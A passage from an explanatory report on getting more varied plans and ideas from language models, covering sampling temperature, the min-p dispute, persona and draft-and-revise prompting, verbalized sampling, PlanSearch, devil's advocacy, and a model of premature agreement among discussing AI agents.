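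For example, suppose two tokens are valid at each choice, and a user raises the temperature as far as possible while keeping 95% of texts free of errors. If a text contains one choice, the model can split 82% to 18% between the two valid tokens, for an effective number of 1.6 out of 2. If it contains 20 choices, the model has to pick a valid token 99.7% of the time at each one, which limits the split to about 95% to 5%. The effective number of texts is then 48, out of just over a million valid ones.

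Most of those million texts differ only in wording, so losing them does little harm to a menu of plans. The loss matters more when one of the 20 choices determines the strategy. A director who asks for ten plans would then see the less likely strategy at least once only 39% of the time, compared with 87% if the text contained only that choice. The chance is lower because keeping the rest of the plan readable requires a lower temperature, even at the choice where variety matters.

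Errors accumulate in the same way. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being nonsense, about 5% of 50-token summaries and 63% of 1,000-token plans will contain at least one nonsense token. A model may recover from a stray word, but it may also continue from a wrong figure or a garbled name as if it were correct.

It therefore makes sense to choose approaches separately from writing the plans. A user could request one-sentence outlines at a higher temperature, discard the incoherent ones, and have a fresh session write up each remaining outline at an ordinary temperature. This suggestion is an inference from the arithmetic, and it can only help if the unusual approaches already have a reasonable probability. The experiments behind the theorem used strings of two to four random numbers, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues caution that in planning, validity depends on context and is often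 a matter of degree.

Evidence from fiction suggests that temperature affects details more than the overall kind of text. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), raising the temperature of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.8 to 1.2 slightly increased the variety of names, styles and tones in its stories but left the variety of genres largely unchanged. A plan's strategy is more like a story's genre than its names, so raising the temperature may not vary strategies much.

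### Temperature compared with human variety

Three studies varied the temperature on tasks that people had also done. All three found that the models' responses remained much less varied than people's.

In their fitness-product experiment, Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, which increased its combinations of setting, need and product type from 89 to 97 and its categories from 22 to 23. People reached 209 combinations and all 28 categories in the same labelling run. For combinations, the share of the gap closed (a technique's gain divided by the distance between the untreated model and the human baseline) is 8 out of 120, or about 7%. At a temperature of 2.0, much of the output was too garbled to categorise.

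In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for ideas for products that would appeal to college students and cost less than $50. The mean pairwise distance between the ideas' embeddings was 0.618 at temperature 0, 0.626 at 0.5 and 0.679 at 1, compared with 0.773 for ideas from students on a product design course. Almost all the gain came between 0.5 and 1, and the difference between 0 and 0.5 was not statistically significant. Since GPT-4o's default temperature is 1, most users already have this gain. Temperatures above 1 often made the output unstable, and even at 1 it was occasionally nonsensical.

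*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) covers the widest range of temperatures. Dong and Yakura had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, then had three models do the same task while playing people with the same backgrounds. They measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others, so a lower score means more variety. People who wrote without AI scored about 0.40 to 0.42. People who received ideas from an AI system, the least varied human group, scored around 0.46. As the temperature rose from 0.5 towards 2.0, the models' scores fell but levelled off at about 0.50.

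Only GPT-4o mini at temperature 2.0 produced more variety, and the extra variety came from broken text. At that setting, 14.3% of its words were gibberish and fewer than 75% of its answers followed the requested format.

These results cover short ideas and metaphors, mostly from older models. They do not rule out a larger effect on a newer model, but errors can accumulate more in a long plan than in a one-line metaphor.

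### The dispute over min-p

Min-p might let users raise the temperature further and get more variety, if it removes nonsense at high temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that it improves both quality and diversity. On school mathematics problems at temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B answered 18.4% correctly with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. It did better with both methods at temperature 0.7, scoring about 35% with min-p and 36% with top-p.

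The evidence on diversity came mainly from human raters. Nguyen and colleagues had 54 people read sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B and score each set out of 10 for quality and diversity. The researchers concluded that min-p was better than top-p on both.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the ratings and disagreed. The original analysis had left out the scores for plain sampling, which uses temperature and no cutoff, even though they made up a third of the data. It had also pooled all the settings, including one in which top-p kept so few tokens that its stories were nearly identical. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p at three temperatures, using the settings meant to give high diversity. After correcting for running 12 tests, they found that min-p had a significant advantage in only one, for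 quality over plain sampling at temperature 3, and in none of the tests of diversity.

Nguyen and colleagues then added the missing scores to their paper and ran another human study, which they believe confirms their claim. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p led in the new study only at high temperatures, where its own quality and diversity scores were lower than at other settings. They also ran the mathematics test on nine models at 31 temperatures, giving each cutoff rule the same number of settings to try, and found little difference between the rules. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p did better than the other rules on two models.

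The critics have the stronger case on diversity, although the ratings don't rule out a small benefit from min-p. At temperature 1 with the high-diversity settings, sets of stories averaged 7.74 for diversity with min-p, 7.66 with plain sampling and 7.04 with top-p. A study with three stories per setting could easily miss a real difference of 0.08, but a difference that small would hardly matter to someone putting together a set of plans to choose from. The comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave a similar result, with min-p slightly above plain sampling and below top-k.

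The dispute also affects the argument over the "Artificial Hivemind", because min-p was the sampling method that Jiang and colleagues tried. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that if min-p does not increase variety, its failure is even weaker evidence about other remedies. This is a fair objection to the inference, but two of them also wrote the critique of min-p, so it is not an independent assessment of the method.

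### When temperature is worth using

Raising the temperature is most useful when a user can easily generate many answers and check them automatically. In programming, for example, a user can draw 100 solutions, test them all and keep one that passes. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) notes that a higher temperature explores more solutions but produces more that are completely wrong. The tests remove the wrong ones. Plans rarely come with such a test, so a person has to read each one, and every incoherent plan takes up their time.

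Even with a test, there is little need for an elaborate mix of temperatures. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) compared the best possible mix with a single temperature chosen to suit the number of answers, measuring how often at least one answer was correct. The mix did better, but typically only by a modest amount.

The model's default temperature, often 1.0, is a reasonable starting point for generating a set of plans to choose from. Lowering it reduces variety somewhat, and small increases are worth trying on short outlines if someone reads the results. Raising the temperature can also add to the effect of other techniques. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), thinking in a mixture of languages at temperature 1.0 produced about as much variety as thinking in English at 2.0, and combining mixed languages with a higher temperature produced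 more.

Users cannot always raise the temperature. Deng and colleagues could not run their temperature test on the reasoning model gpt-5.6-sol, which has no temperature setting, and Dong and Yakura could not set Claude Sonnet 4.6's temperature above 1.0. Users of such models have to get variety in other ways, such as changing the prompt.

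## Prompting with personas, constraints and revised lists

Changing the prompt can change the strategy a plan starts with, without raising the model's temperature. Some prompts make sessions less alike by giving each one a different starting point. Others reduce fixation, the tendency of later ideas in a session to repeat earlier ones. A prompt that helps with one of these problems can make the other worse.

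### Five kinds of prompt

The director of the appliance company could try any of the following, each after the same briefing about the cheaper rivals:

| Technique | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| A persona for each session | "You are a hospital porter who rents a small flat and cooks for three children. Propose one plan for the company." |
| A constraint for each session | "Propose one plan for the company. It must not change any product." |
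| A list from one session | "List 20 plans for the company, one sentence each. No two may win customers back in the same way." |
| Draft and revise | "Write ten plan titles. If any two would work in the same way, change one. Then describe each plan in two sentences." |
| Verbalized sampling | "Propose five plans for the company and give the probability of each." |

In persona prompting, the user opens many sessions and tells each one to answer as a different person. The persona makes certain words more likely but gives the model no new knowledge. For example, a session told to answer as a hospital porter is more likely to write about rent, shift work and small kitchens than one with no persona. The personas have to differ because using the same one in every session mostly moves all the answers in the same direction.

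A stakeholder viewpoint is a persona with a connection to the problem. For the appliance maker, these might be a supermarket buyer, a repair technician and a customer who switched to a rival. Deng and colleagues recommend that companies use similar personas, such as a physical therapist, a competitive powerlifter and a rural user with no gym nearby for a fitness brand. They did not test such hand-picked sets.

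A constraint works by ruling out the usual answer. A director who notices that every plan depends on customers paying more can forbid price rises. When nobody has noticed the shared assumption, random constraints are useful because one of them may exclude it by luck. Terwiesch and colleagues found that requirements such as a product that folds flat into an envelope raised variety, and that extreme but possible requirements worked better than impossible ones. However, a plan may be built around a restriction the company doesn't have. The AI planner can then rewrite the plan in a fresh session, removing the restriction but keeping the approach.

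### Ordinary people and famous innovators

Deng and colleagues ran the most detailed test of personas. They added two groups of 99 GPT-4o sessions to their fitness-product experiment, again asking for ten ideas one at a time and counting combinations of setting, need and product type.

In the first group, the model answered each session as a different innovator from the fitness business, such as the founder of Lululemon. In the second, it answered each session as a different ordinary person, drawn at random from a public collection of over 200,000 invented descriptions. Few of these people had any connection with fitness. They included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, an award-winning ink chemist and a small-business owner in Memphis who distrusts IT services.

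The researchers expected personas of ordinary people to produce more variety than those of famous founders. Texts often mention famous founders together, so their names may lead a model to similar ideas. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a founder is more creative than a chemist, because a persona only affects where in its knowledge the model starts.

| Source of ideas | Combinations in all 990 ideas | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per further idea |
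|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 8.7 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, famous innovators | 164 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 14.1 | 0.88 |
| People | 208 | 14.3 | 1.02 |

Ordinary personas closed the whole gap in combinations, and famous innovators closed 63% of it. The gain came from the sessions' first ideas. Those from ten ordinary personas covered about as many categories as those from ten people, with no statistically significant difference.

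After the first idea, the model explored more slowly in sessions with an ordinary persona than in sessions without one. The persona's description stays in the conversation, so if the persona is a retired politician, each later idea is also one that a retired politician might have. Personas based on famous innovators had no significant effect on fixation.

The personas reached the same number of combinations as people but may have had different ideas, and Deng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the ideas. In smaller samples, ordinary personas covered slightly less than people did. Groups of ten sessions, with ten ideas each, averaged 57.4 combinations and 24.4 categories, compared with 59.2 and 26.3 for groups of ten people.

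### Drafting and revising

To reduce fixation, Deng and colleagues used a draft-and-revise prompt, which they call chain-of-thought prompting. In one reply, the model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then described each idea in a sentence. They expected this to help because titles contain few words for the model to repeat in later ideas, and because the review instructions explicitly tell the model to depart from what it has just written.

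The researchers also had people follow the procedure. Participants typed ten short summaries on one page, then revised them to make them more distinct. After exclusions, 83 people remained, so the researchers cut all the other groups to 83 for the comparison.

| Source of ideas | Combinations, ordinary procedure | Combinations, draft and revise | New categories per further idea, before and after |
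|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | 85 | 152 | 1.02 → 1.35 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 190 | 240 | 0.88 → 1.07 |
| People | 196 | 184 | 1.02 → 1.04 |

Without personas, draft-and-revise closed 60% of the gap. With ordinary personas, it produced 22% more combinations than people working normally. It had much less effect on starting points. Without a persona, the number of categories in ten first ideas rose only from 8.7 to 9.3. The techniques therefore complement each other, since personas make sessions differ from one another and draft-and-revise widens the range of ideas within each session. Even with both, each idea in a session added only about one new category on average, out of a theoretical maximum of three.

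The result of combining the two techniques may come partly from two extra steps in the persona prompt, in which the model considered what the persona would value and how that person would approach each idea. Nobody tested how much those steps contributed.

People gained nothing from the procedure. Deng and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to drop a line of thought when told to, whereas models follow such instructions without tiring. The participants may also not have tried hard. They were paid survey takers with little reason to rethink ten ideas, and their instructions let them just add detail to any idea that already seemed unique. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a motivated team would not benefit from the procedure.

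Draft-and-revise also had the model write all ten ideas in one reply instead of one at a time. To separate this effect from that of revision, Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to revise ideas it had already written one by one. Combinations rose from 85 to 103 without personas and from 190 to 203 with them, about a quarter of the gain from the full procedure in each case. Most of the benefit seems to come from drafting the whole set in brief before developing any of it. A director with five finished premium plans can therefore expect more variety from starting again with titles than from asking the model to make the existing plans more different.

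### Newer models and the choice between one session and many

Deng and colleagues repeated the experiments with two newer models, Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. The table shows the number of combinations in up to 990 ideas, compared with 208 for people.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | gemini-3.1-pro-preview | gpt-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Draft and revise | 162 | 135 | 144 |
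| Famous innovators | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas, draft and revise | 264 | 274 | 263 |

Without help, the newer models were less varied than GPT-4o, but the combined technique still raised them well above the human baseline. The advantage of ordinary personas over famous innovators shrank from 44 combinations to 19 on the Gemini model and 26 on gpt-5.6-sol. The difference on gpt-5.6-sol could be due to chance. Deng and colleagues speculate that newer models follow any persona more closely, which would make the choice between the two kinds matter less.

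Ten first ideas from gpt-5.6-sol covered 4.2 categories, close to the minimum of three that ten identical ideas would cover, so most sessions opened with nearly the same product. Not every newer model has this problem, since the Gemini model's first ideas covered 9.1 categories, slightly more than GPT-4o's. Draft-and-revise without personas raised the coverage of first ideas to about 8 categories on gpt-5.6-sol but lowered it to 7.1 on the Gemini model.

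These results can help a user who wants ten ideas choose between asking one session for all ten and asking ten sessions for one each. The one-session figures below are estimates that add two numbers: the three categories covered by a session's first idea, and roughly how many more the next nine ideas would cover at the measured rates. The other figures are measured averages for first ideas.

| gpt-5.6-sol with | Categories in ten ideas from one session | Categories in first ideas from ten sessions |
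|---|---|---|
| No persona | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Draft and revise | about 16 | 8.3 |
| Ordinary personas | about 10 | 13.1 |
| Ordinary personas, draft and revise | about 14 | 15.1 |

Without personas, one session is clearly better than many, but with ordinary personas it is better to open many sessions and take an idea or two from each. Draft-and-revise in a single session does about as well on this measure as combining it with ten personas, and it needs only one request, so it is a sensible first choice for a list of about ten plans. Personas matter more when generating hundreds of plans, because sessions without them soon repeat one another.

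### When personas reduced variety

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. Boussioux and colleagues (2024) compared people's business ideas for a circular economy, in which companies reuse materials and products, with ideas that GPT-4 wrote. The GPT-4 prompts included no persona, a random persona or an expert persona. Terwiesch and colleagues later reanalysed the ideas with embeddings, comparing 54 ideas from people with 30 from each kind of prompt. They made four comparisons, analysing the problems GPT-4 identified and the solutions it proposed separately for each of two ways of asking for ideas.

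Random personas produced the least varied ideas in all four cases. They raised the average similarity between ideas by 0.06 to 0.10 (the range was 0.47–0.60 without a persona and 0.56–0.68 with random ones). With expert personas, average similarity stayed within about 0.02 of its level without a persona. People's ideas were far more varied, with average similarities of 0.25 for problems and 0.38 for solutions. With 30 ideas per condition, any one of these differences between prompts could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why all four point the same way.

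This result deserves some weight because a business proposal is more like a company plan than a one-sentence idea for a fitness product is. The use of embeddings to measure variety does not explain the result, since Terwiesch and colleagues used the same measure and found that random personas raised GPT-4o's variety on their own product task.

The task may explain the difference. In the experiments where personas helped, the person described could use the product. A nursing student who works nights has different needs from a student in a jazz band, and an AI can turn those needs into product ideas. A persona's daily life leads less directly to a business model for recycled materials, so the AI may mention the persona and then propose a familiar scheme. If this is right, a hospital porter persona would help an appliance maker find unmet needs but would be less useful for restructuring its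 supply chain, where a supplier or factory manager might be a better choice.

The choice of personas also matters. In another test by Terwiesch and colleagues, personas of nearly identical business undergraduates produced less variety than those of a mixed group of students, and so did outlandish personas such as Mars colonists. The model may matter too, since Boussioux and colleagues used GPT-4, an older model that may have been less responsive to personas. No experiment has separated the effect of the model from that of the personas chosen. Personas also fell short in a test by Dong and Yakura, where models wrote less varied metaphors than people did, even when given personas with the same backgrounds as those people.

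Before relying on personas, a user can test them by running ten sessions with personas and ten without, each producing a one-sentence plan from the same briefing. Someone who doesn't know which plans used personas then counts the different approaches in each group. Deng and colleagues recommend judging a set of personas by how varied their first ideas are. A long, realistic biography doesn't help if it leads to the same plan as the others.

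### Selecting and evolving a set of personas

If a persona's value depends on the others in the set, it may be better to choose the whole set at once. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) represented each persona by an embedding and compared ways of building a set whose embeddings are well spread out. These methods do not depend on the task, so a user can build a set once and reuse it.

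Two of the methods select from an existing pool. The first aims for coverage, choosing personas so that as many people in the pool as possible are similar to someone in the set. The second aims for separation. It chooses the set $S$ of a given size whose two most similar members are as far apart as possible, where $d$ is the distance between embeddings:

$$\max_{S} \; \min_{\substack{p, q \in S \\ p \neq q}} d(p, q)$$

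Suppose a pool of personas contains forty nurses, forty teachers and one falconer. Choosing two for coverage would give a nurse and a teacher, while choosing two for separation would probably include the falconer.

The other two methods write new personas. The first divides the embedding space into cells and samples until it has filled every cell it can reach about equally. The second, an evolutionary method, picks personas that score highly for being far from their neighbours or in sparse regions, and has a language model rewrite them using written feedback on those scores. It keeps the new versions that score well and removes near-duplicates. After several rounds, the set contains personas unlike any in the original pool.

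The researchers' figures show how much coverage and separation conflict. In a random set, the closest two personas were 13.7 apart, and 59% of the pool was within a fixed distance of someone in the set. Selecting for coverage raised that share to 90% but reduced the smallest distance to 10.5. Selecting for separation increased that distance to 21.0, but almost nobody else in the pool resembled the chosen personas. Evolved personas were even farther apart, at 24.4.

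Moon and colleagues then had Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, answer as these personas. One task was the Alternative Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a tin can. Evolved personas raised the diversity of answers by 79% and their originality by 26% compared with no persona, and 98.5% of the answers were still valid.

That comparison is between evolved personas and none, and any reasonable set of personas would probably provide some of the benefit. The comparison with random personas is more informative. On open-ended requests from real chatbot users, evolved personas nearly doubled the distance between answers. This result needs some caution because embeddings were used both to choose the personas and to measure the answers, and an unusual character may change the wording more than the idea. The tasks were also much shorter than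 planning tasks.

When the goal is a menu of plans, evolved personas suit someone looking for an unusual plan that would otherwise not appear. Someone who wants to see the main possibilities may do better with personas chosen for coverage, because a set made up entirely of outliers could leave out the views of ordinary customers and managers.

### Lists and verbalized sampling

The simplest technique is to ask one session for many answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models on requests with many valid answers, such as telling a joke. They scored each set of answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the best total possible for a set of that size. Asking for all the answers in one prompt gave more varied sets than asking for one or two at a time.

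When writing a list, the model has its earlier items in context and can avoid repeating them, while separate sessions with the same prompt keep returning the most likely answer. Fixation slows the growth of a list, but on most models that is a smaller problem than starting in the same place every time. Full plans are too long to list by the dozen, so a list works best for one-sentence outlines.

In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model writes several answers and gives a probability for each. Software can then pick one at random according to those probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. If the planner gives a premium range 0.5, cost cuts 0.3 and supermarket supply 0.2, the software would choose supermarket supply one time in five, while an ordinary request might almost never produce that plan.

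Asking for a range of plans should help because a model with mode collapse gives the most typical response to any request. If asked for one plan, it gives the usual one, but a typical response to a request for a range of plans contains several different ones. The technique also takes the random choice away from the model, which matters because some models can describe a set of probabilities but fail to follow them when choosing an answer.

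In an independent test, verbalized sampling improved both the variety and the quality of stories compared with ordinary sampling. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, had two small open-weight models write 30 stories or book continuations for each of 100 prompts on two benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B, verbalized sampling raised the variety of the stories from 30.2 to 42.1 and their quality from 36.1 to 42.3, both on scales up to 100. Variety and quality also rose in the other three combinations of model and benchmark, though quality rose by only 1.2 points in one of them. The test is fairly convincing because Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing method.

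However, Xu and colleagues compared verbalized sampling only with asking for one response at a time, so their test does not show whether asking for probabilities helps. Liu and colleagues got more varied sets from a plain list than from asking for one or two answers at a time, so some or all of the benefit may come from requesting several answers at once. Someone building a menu can therefore start with a plain list, which is simpler.

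If a user asks the model for probabilities, the director should not see them beside the plans when choosing. Each probability is the model's estimate of how likely it would be to give that answer, and a reader could easily mistake it for the plan's chance of success.

### Varying the plan before writing the code

Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration, in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, that varying the plan can be more useful than varying the finished program. They noticed that repeated attempts at a programming problem usually changed small details of the code but kept the same mistaken idea. They first tested how much the idea matters by having GPT-4o-mini write five solution sketches for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. Programs from the same sketch tended to nearly all pass or nearly all fail, so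 another attempt at a bad sketch was mostly wasted.

Their method, PlanSearch, produces different sketches in these steps:

1. The model writes about three to six short observations about the problem.
2. A program forms every set of up to two observations, including the empty set. With $n$ observations, this gives $1 + n + \binom{n}{2}$ sets, or 16 when there are five.
3. For each set, the model writes further observations that build on it, and the program combines these in the same way.
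4. The model turns each combination into a strategy in plain language, and then writes a second strategy for extra variety.
5. The model writes code for each strategy.

With PlanSearch and 200 attempts per problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 77.0% of a set of competition problems. With existing models, 200 ordinary attempts reached 60.6%, and the best single-attempt score for any model was 41.4%. Across the models and methods Wang and colleagues tested, the variety of ideas closely predicted the gain from more attempts. Models have improved greatly at programming since 2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

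The appliance maker could adapt the first steps. Suppose its managers list five facts: sales fell after a price rise, the factory has spare capacity, two supermarkets have asked about own-brand products, repairs are profitable, and most buyers are over 50. Sixteen sessions could each receive a different set of up to two facts and write a one-sentence plan using them. One session would receive only the spare capacity and the supermarkets' requests, which point directly to a plan missing from the original menu. These facts are more relevant to the decision than a random persona, and managers can check them before any planner uses them.

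This adaptation is untested, and it would not provide all the benefits of PlanSearch. Wang and colleagues could run every program against test cases, so a bad strategy wasted only computing time. The managers would have to judge all sixteen plans themselves. A plan built on two facts may also ignore a third that rules it out, so a fresh session should check each promising outline against the full briefing before anyone develops it.

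## Adding a devil's advocate or an opposing planner

Personas and constraints give planners different starting points, but the planners never respond to one another's plans. A user can also tell one session to disagree. Depending on the instruction, that session either proposes another plan or only changes how the director judges the existing ones.

### Critics, rivals and dissenters

For the appliance company, the instructions might read as follows:

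| Role | Sample instruction | Effect on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | "Here is the leading plan. Name the assumption most likely to be false, explain how the plan would then fail, and say what evidence would settle the matter." | No new plan, but reasons to rank the existing ones differently |
| Rival | "Former customers have less money than before and will buy the cheapest appliance that works. Write the best full plan for the company, with a budget and a timetable." | A new plan |
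| Dissenter | "Here are interviews with 20 former customers, which the other planners have not seen. Recommend a plan, and keep to it unless someone gives you evidence against it." | A new plan if the evidence points to one, and new information about the others |

Management researchers call it devil's advocacy when a critic argues against the leading plan, and dialectical inquiry when a rival builds a counterplan on opposing assumptions. Authentic dissent comes from a person who disagreed before anyone asked for objections. The closest equivalent among AI planners is a session with different evidence, or a different model that reaches another answer without being told to.

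A devil's advocate can correctly identify every weakness in the five premium plans and still leave the director with only those plans. Cosier, who compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, says the fundamental difference is that only dialectical inquiry requires an alternative course of action. Cosier also suggests that managers might get the benefits without an alternative. That may be true for someone who wants to judge a single plan better, but someone who wants a varied set of plans needs the alternative itself.

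In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complex planning task with either a devil's advocate or an opposing planner. The groups that used devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer to produce plans. A user could therefore have a devil's advocate find the weakest assumption first, then have an opposing planner start from the opposite assumption, though the study did not test that combination.

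### What happens in groups of people

The standard evidence for devil's advocacy is Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not.

It is less clear whether a critic or a counterplan helps more. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from half a century of research. Case and field studies, mostly of practising managers, supported dialectical inquiry (a counterplan), while experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy (a critic). The experiments have the advantage of a comparison group, but students working on a set exercise have less at stake than managers planning for their own company, and less knowledge to build a counterplan from.

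Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, doubted that assigned disagreement could replace genuine disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of two experiments on the question. In the first, participants thought they were in groups of four, discussing by computer how much to pay an injury victim, but the messages were preprogrammed. Each participant read that two others also favoured a low sum, and in some groups a third person argued for a high one. Participants were told either that this was the third person's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were the same either way.

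Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position. The technique is meant to make people question that position.

The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), bears more directly on menus because it counted solutions. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who typed the same script in every condition. In one condition the accomplice was an authentic dissenter. In the other three the accomplice played devil's advocate, and the group either did not know the accomplice's real view, knew that it matched the script, or knew that it did not. Only authentic dissent led participants to propose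 more solutions, and more creative ones. An assigned devil's advocate had no significant effect, even when the group knew that the advocate believed the argument.

These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because devil's advocacy can improve a judgment about an existing plan without prompting anyone to think of new plans. The lack of a significant effect also does not rule out that assigned dissent had some effect. Nemeth's explanation is largely social: people know that the advocate is playing a part and that they cannot persuade the advocate to change position. An AI planner that reads a critique has only the text, so the finding may not apply to AI planners revising their drafts. It is more relevant to a director who knows that the critic was following an instruction.

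Genuine disagreement also worked better than a devil's advocate in an experiment with real discussions among 201 employees and managers in groups of three (*Productive conflict in group decision making*, 2002). Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and differing preferences among the members countered this tendency more effectively. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied groups that repeatedly divided money between two options. The tendency to keep backing a losing option fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

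### The value of having the right option present

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports the most informative experiment for someone building a menu of plans, because it separates the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a good option proposed. Groups of three chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The task was a hidden profile, meaning that no member's own information revealed the best answer but the group's combined information did. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses. Each member read only some of this information, which showed three strengths and three weaknesses for the best candidate, but four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others.

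The researchers recorded whom each person preferred and then formed the groups.

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, but all prefer wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one prefers the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member preferred a wrong candidate, although this result is only just statistically significant. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15 and brought up 71% of the available information instead of 54%. Groups in which all three members preferred different candidates brought up more information than groups with one dissenter (74% compared with 67%), but they chose the best candidate no more often. A single dissenter may therefore be enough to start a proper discussion.

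The larger gain came from having someone who already favoured the best candidate. This supports adding a rival plan over adding a critic, because someone has to propose the best plan before anyone can argue for it. However, the researchers could not assign preferences at random, so part of the gain may have arisen because people who saw past misleading information were better judges. Disagreement alone also does not always help. In the first hidden-profile experiment, which Stasser and Titus published in 1985, groups with conflicting preferences found the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that agreed.

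The experiment suggests giving AI planning sessions different evidence instead of telling one of them to object. The appliance company's sixteen sessions with different facts would do this, as long as each one recommends a plan before reading the others' plans.

### Language models as critics

Early work with language models concentrated on decisions that have a correct answer. Chiang, Lu and colleagues added an AI devil's advocate to groups of people predicting risks (*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, 2024). It led the groups to examine the information more carefully and could improve their decisions under the right conditions. These findings may not apply to current AI planners, because the study used models that are now out of date and tested predictions rather than plans.

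In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) used a task with no single correct answer. They asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first round of ideas, a third of the students only reflected on their work, and a third read guidance on conflicts between the people affected. The rest received eight objections from an AI critic over two rounds, with each objection made from the viewpoint of someone the design might harm. All the students then revised their proposals.

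| | Reflection | Written guidance | AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas added per student | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas edited per student | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas deleted by all 15 students | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Students with the AI critic edited over three times as many ideas as those who reflected alone. One student had proposed that software merge duplicate reports. The critic objected that residents might feel their efforts counted for less, so the student changed the design to add each resident's name to the existing report. But the critic did not lead students to add more new ideas than reflection did, and the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. Written guidance clearly reduced additions. Students in all three groups reported little rethinking of the design goal.

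One would expect this from a role that only attacks existing plans. The study counted changes and collected the students' own ratings, so it does not show whether the edits made the designs better. The students could also weaken the criticism by marking parts of their design as settled before the second round of objections, and 11 of the 15 did this to protect ideas they already had, such as using a chatbot. A director who exempts the premium strategy from criticism would likewise protect the assumption that most needs checking.

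### How discussion can remove dissent

Users may want several AI planners to argue before a person sees the proposed plans, but the planners may agree too soon. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of premature agreement and tests it on nine language models.

In their main task, five agents (sessions that can read one another's messages) acted as a hiring panel. A shared briefing favoured the weaker of two candidates, but the agents' private notes, taken together, favoured the stronger one. Each agent first answered alone, then published a recommendation and shared at most one private note in each of three discussion rounds. In every round, Mansuri and colleagues also asked each agent separately for its own answer and told it that nobody else would see it. They call this the private answer and do not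 claim that it is what a model really believes.

The mathematical model uses four quantities:

- The withholding rate $c$ is the chance that an agent publishes the majority's answer when its own private answer was different.
- The internalization rate $a$ is the chance that the private answer of such an agent also changes to the majority's.
- The reconsideration rate $\rho$ governs agents that publish their own answer. They reconsider with a probability of $\rho$ times the share of visible answers that disagree with theirs.
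- The chance that reconsidering leads to the correct answer is $r$.

Imagine a large group in which almost every agent is wrong. The few correct agents always face a wrong majority. In each round, a share $ca$ of them withhold their answer and adopt the wrong one. Another share, $(1-c)\rho(1-r)$, publish the correct answer but reconsider and go wrong. Meanwhile, the correct answers that do appear lead some wrong agents to reconsider, which adds $(1-c)\rho r$ for every correct agent. Writing $\gamma = \rho(2r-1)$ for the net correction rate, the number of correct agents grows only if

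$$(1-c)\gamma > ca, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

Discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if publishing dissent corrects agents faster than withholding it converts them to the majority view. The two effects balance at the critical rate $c^*$.

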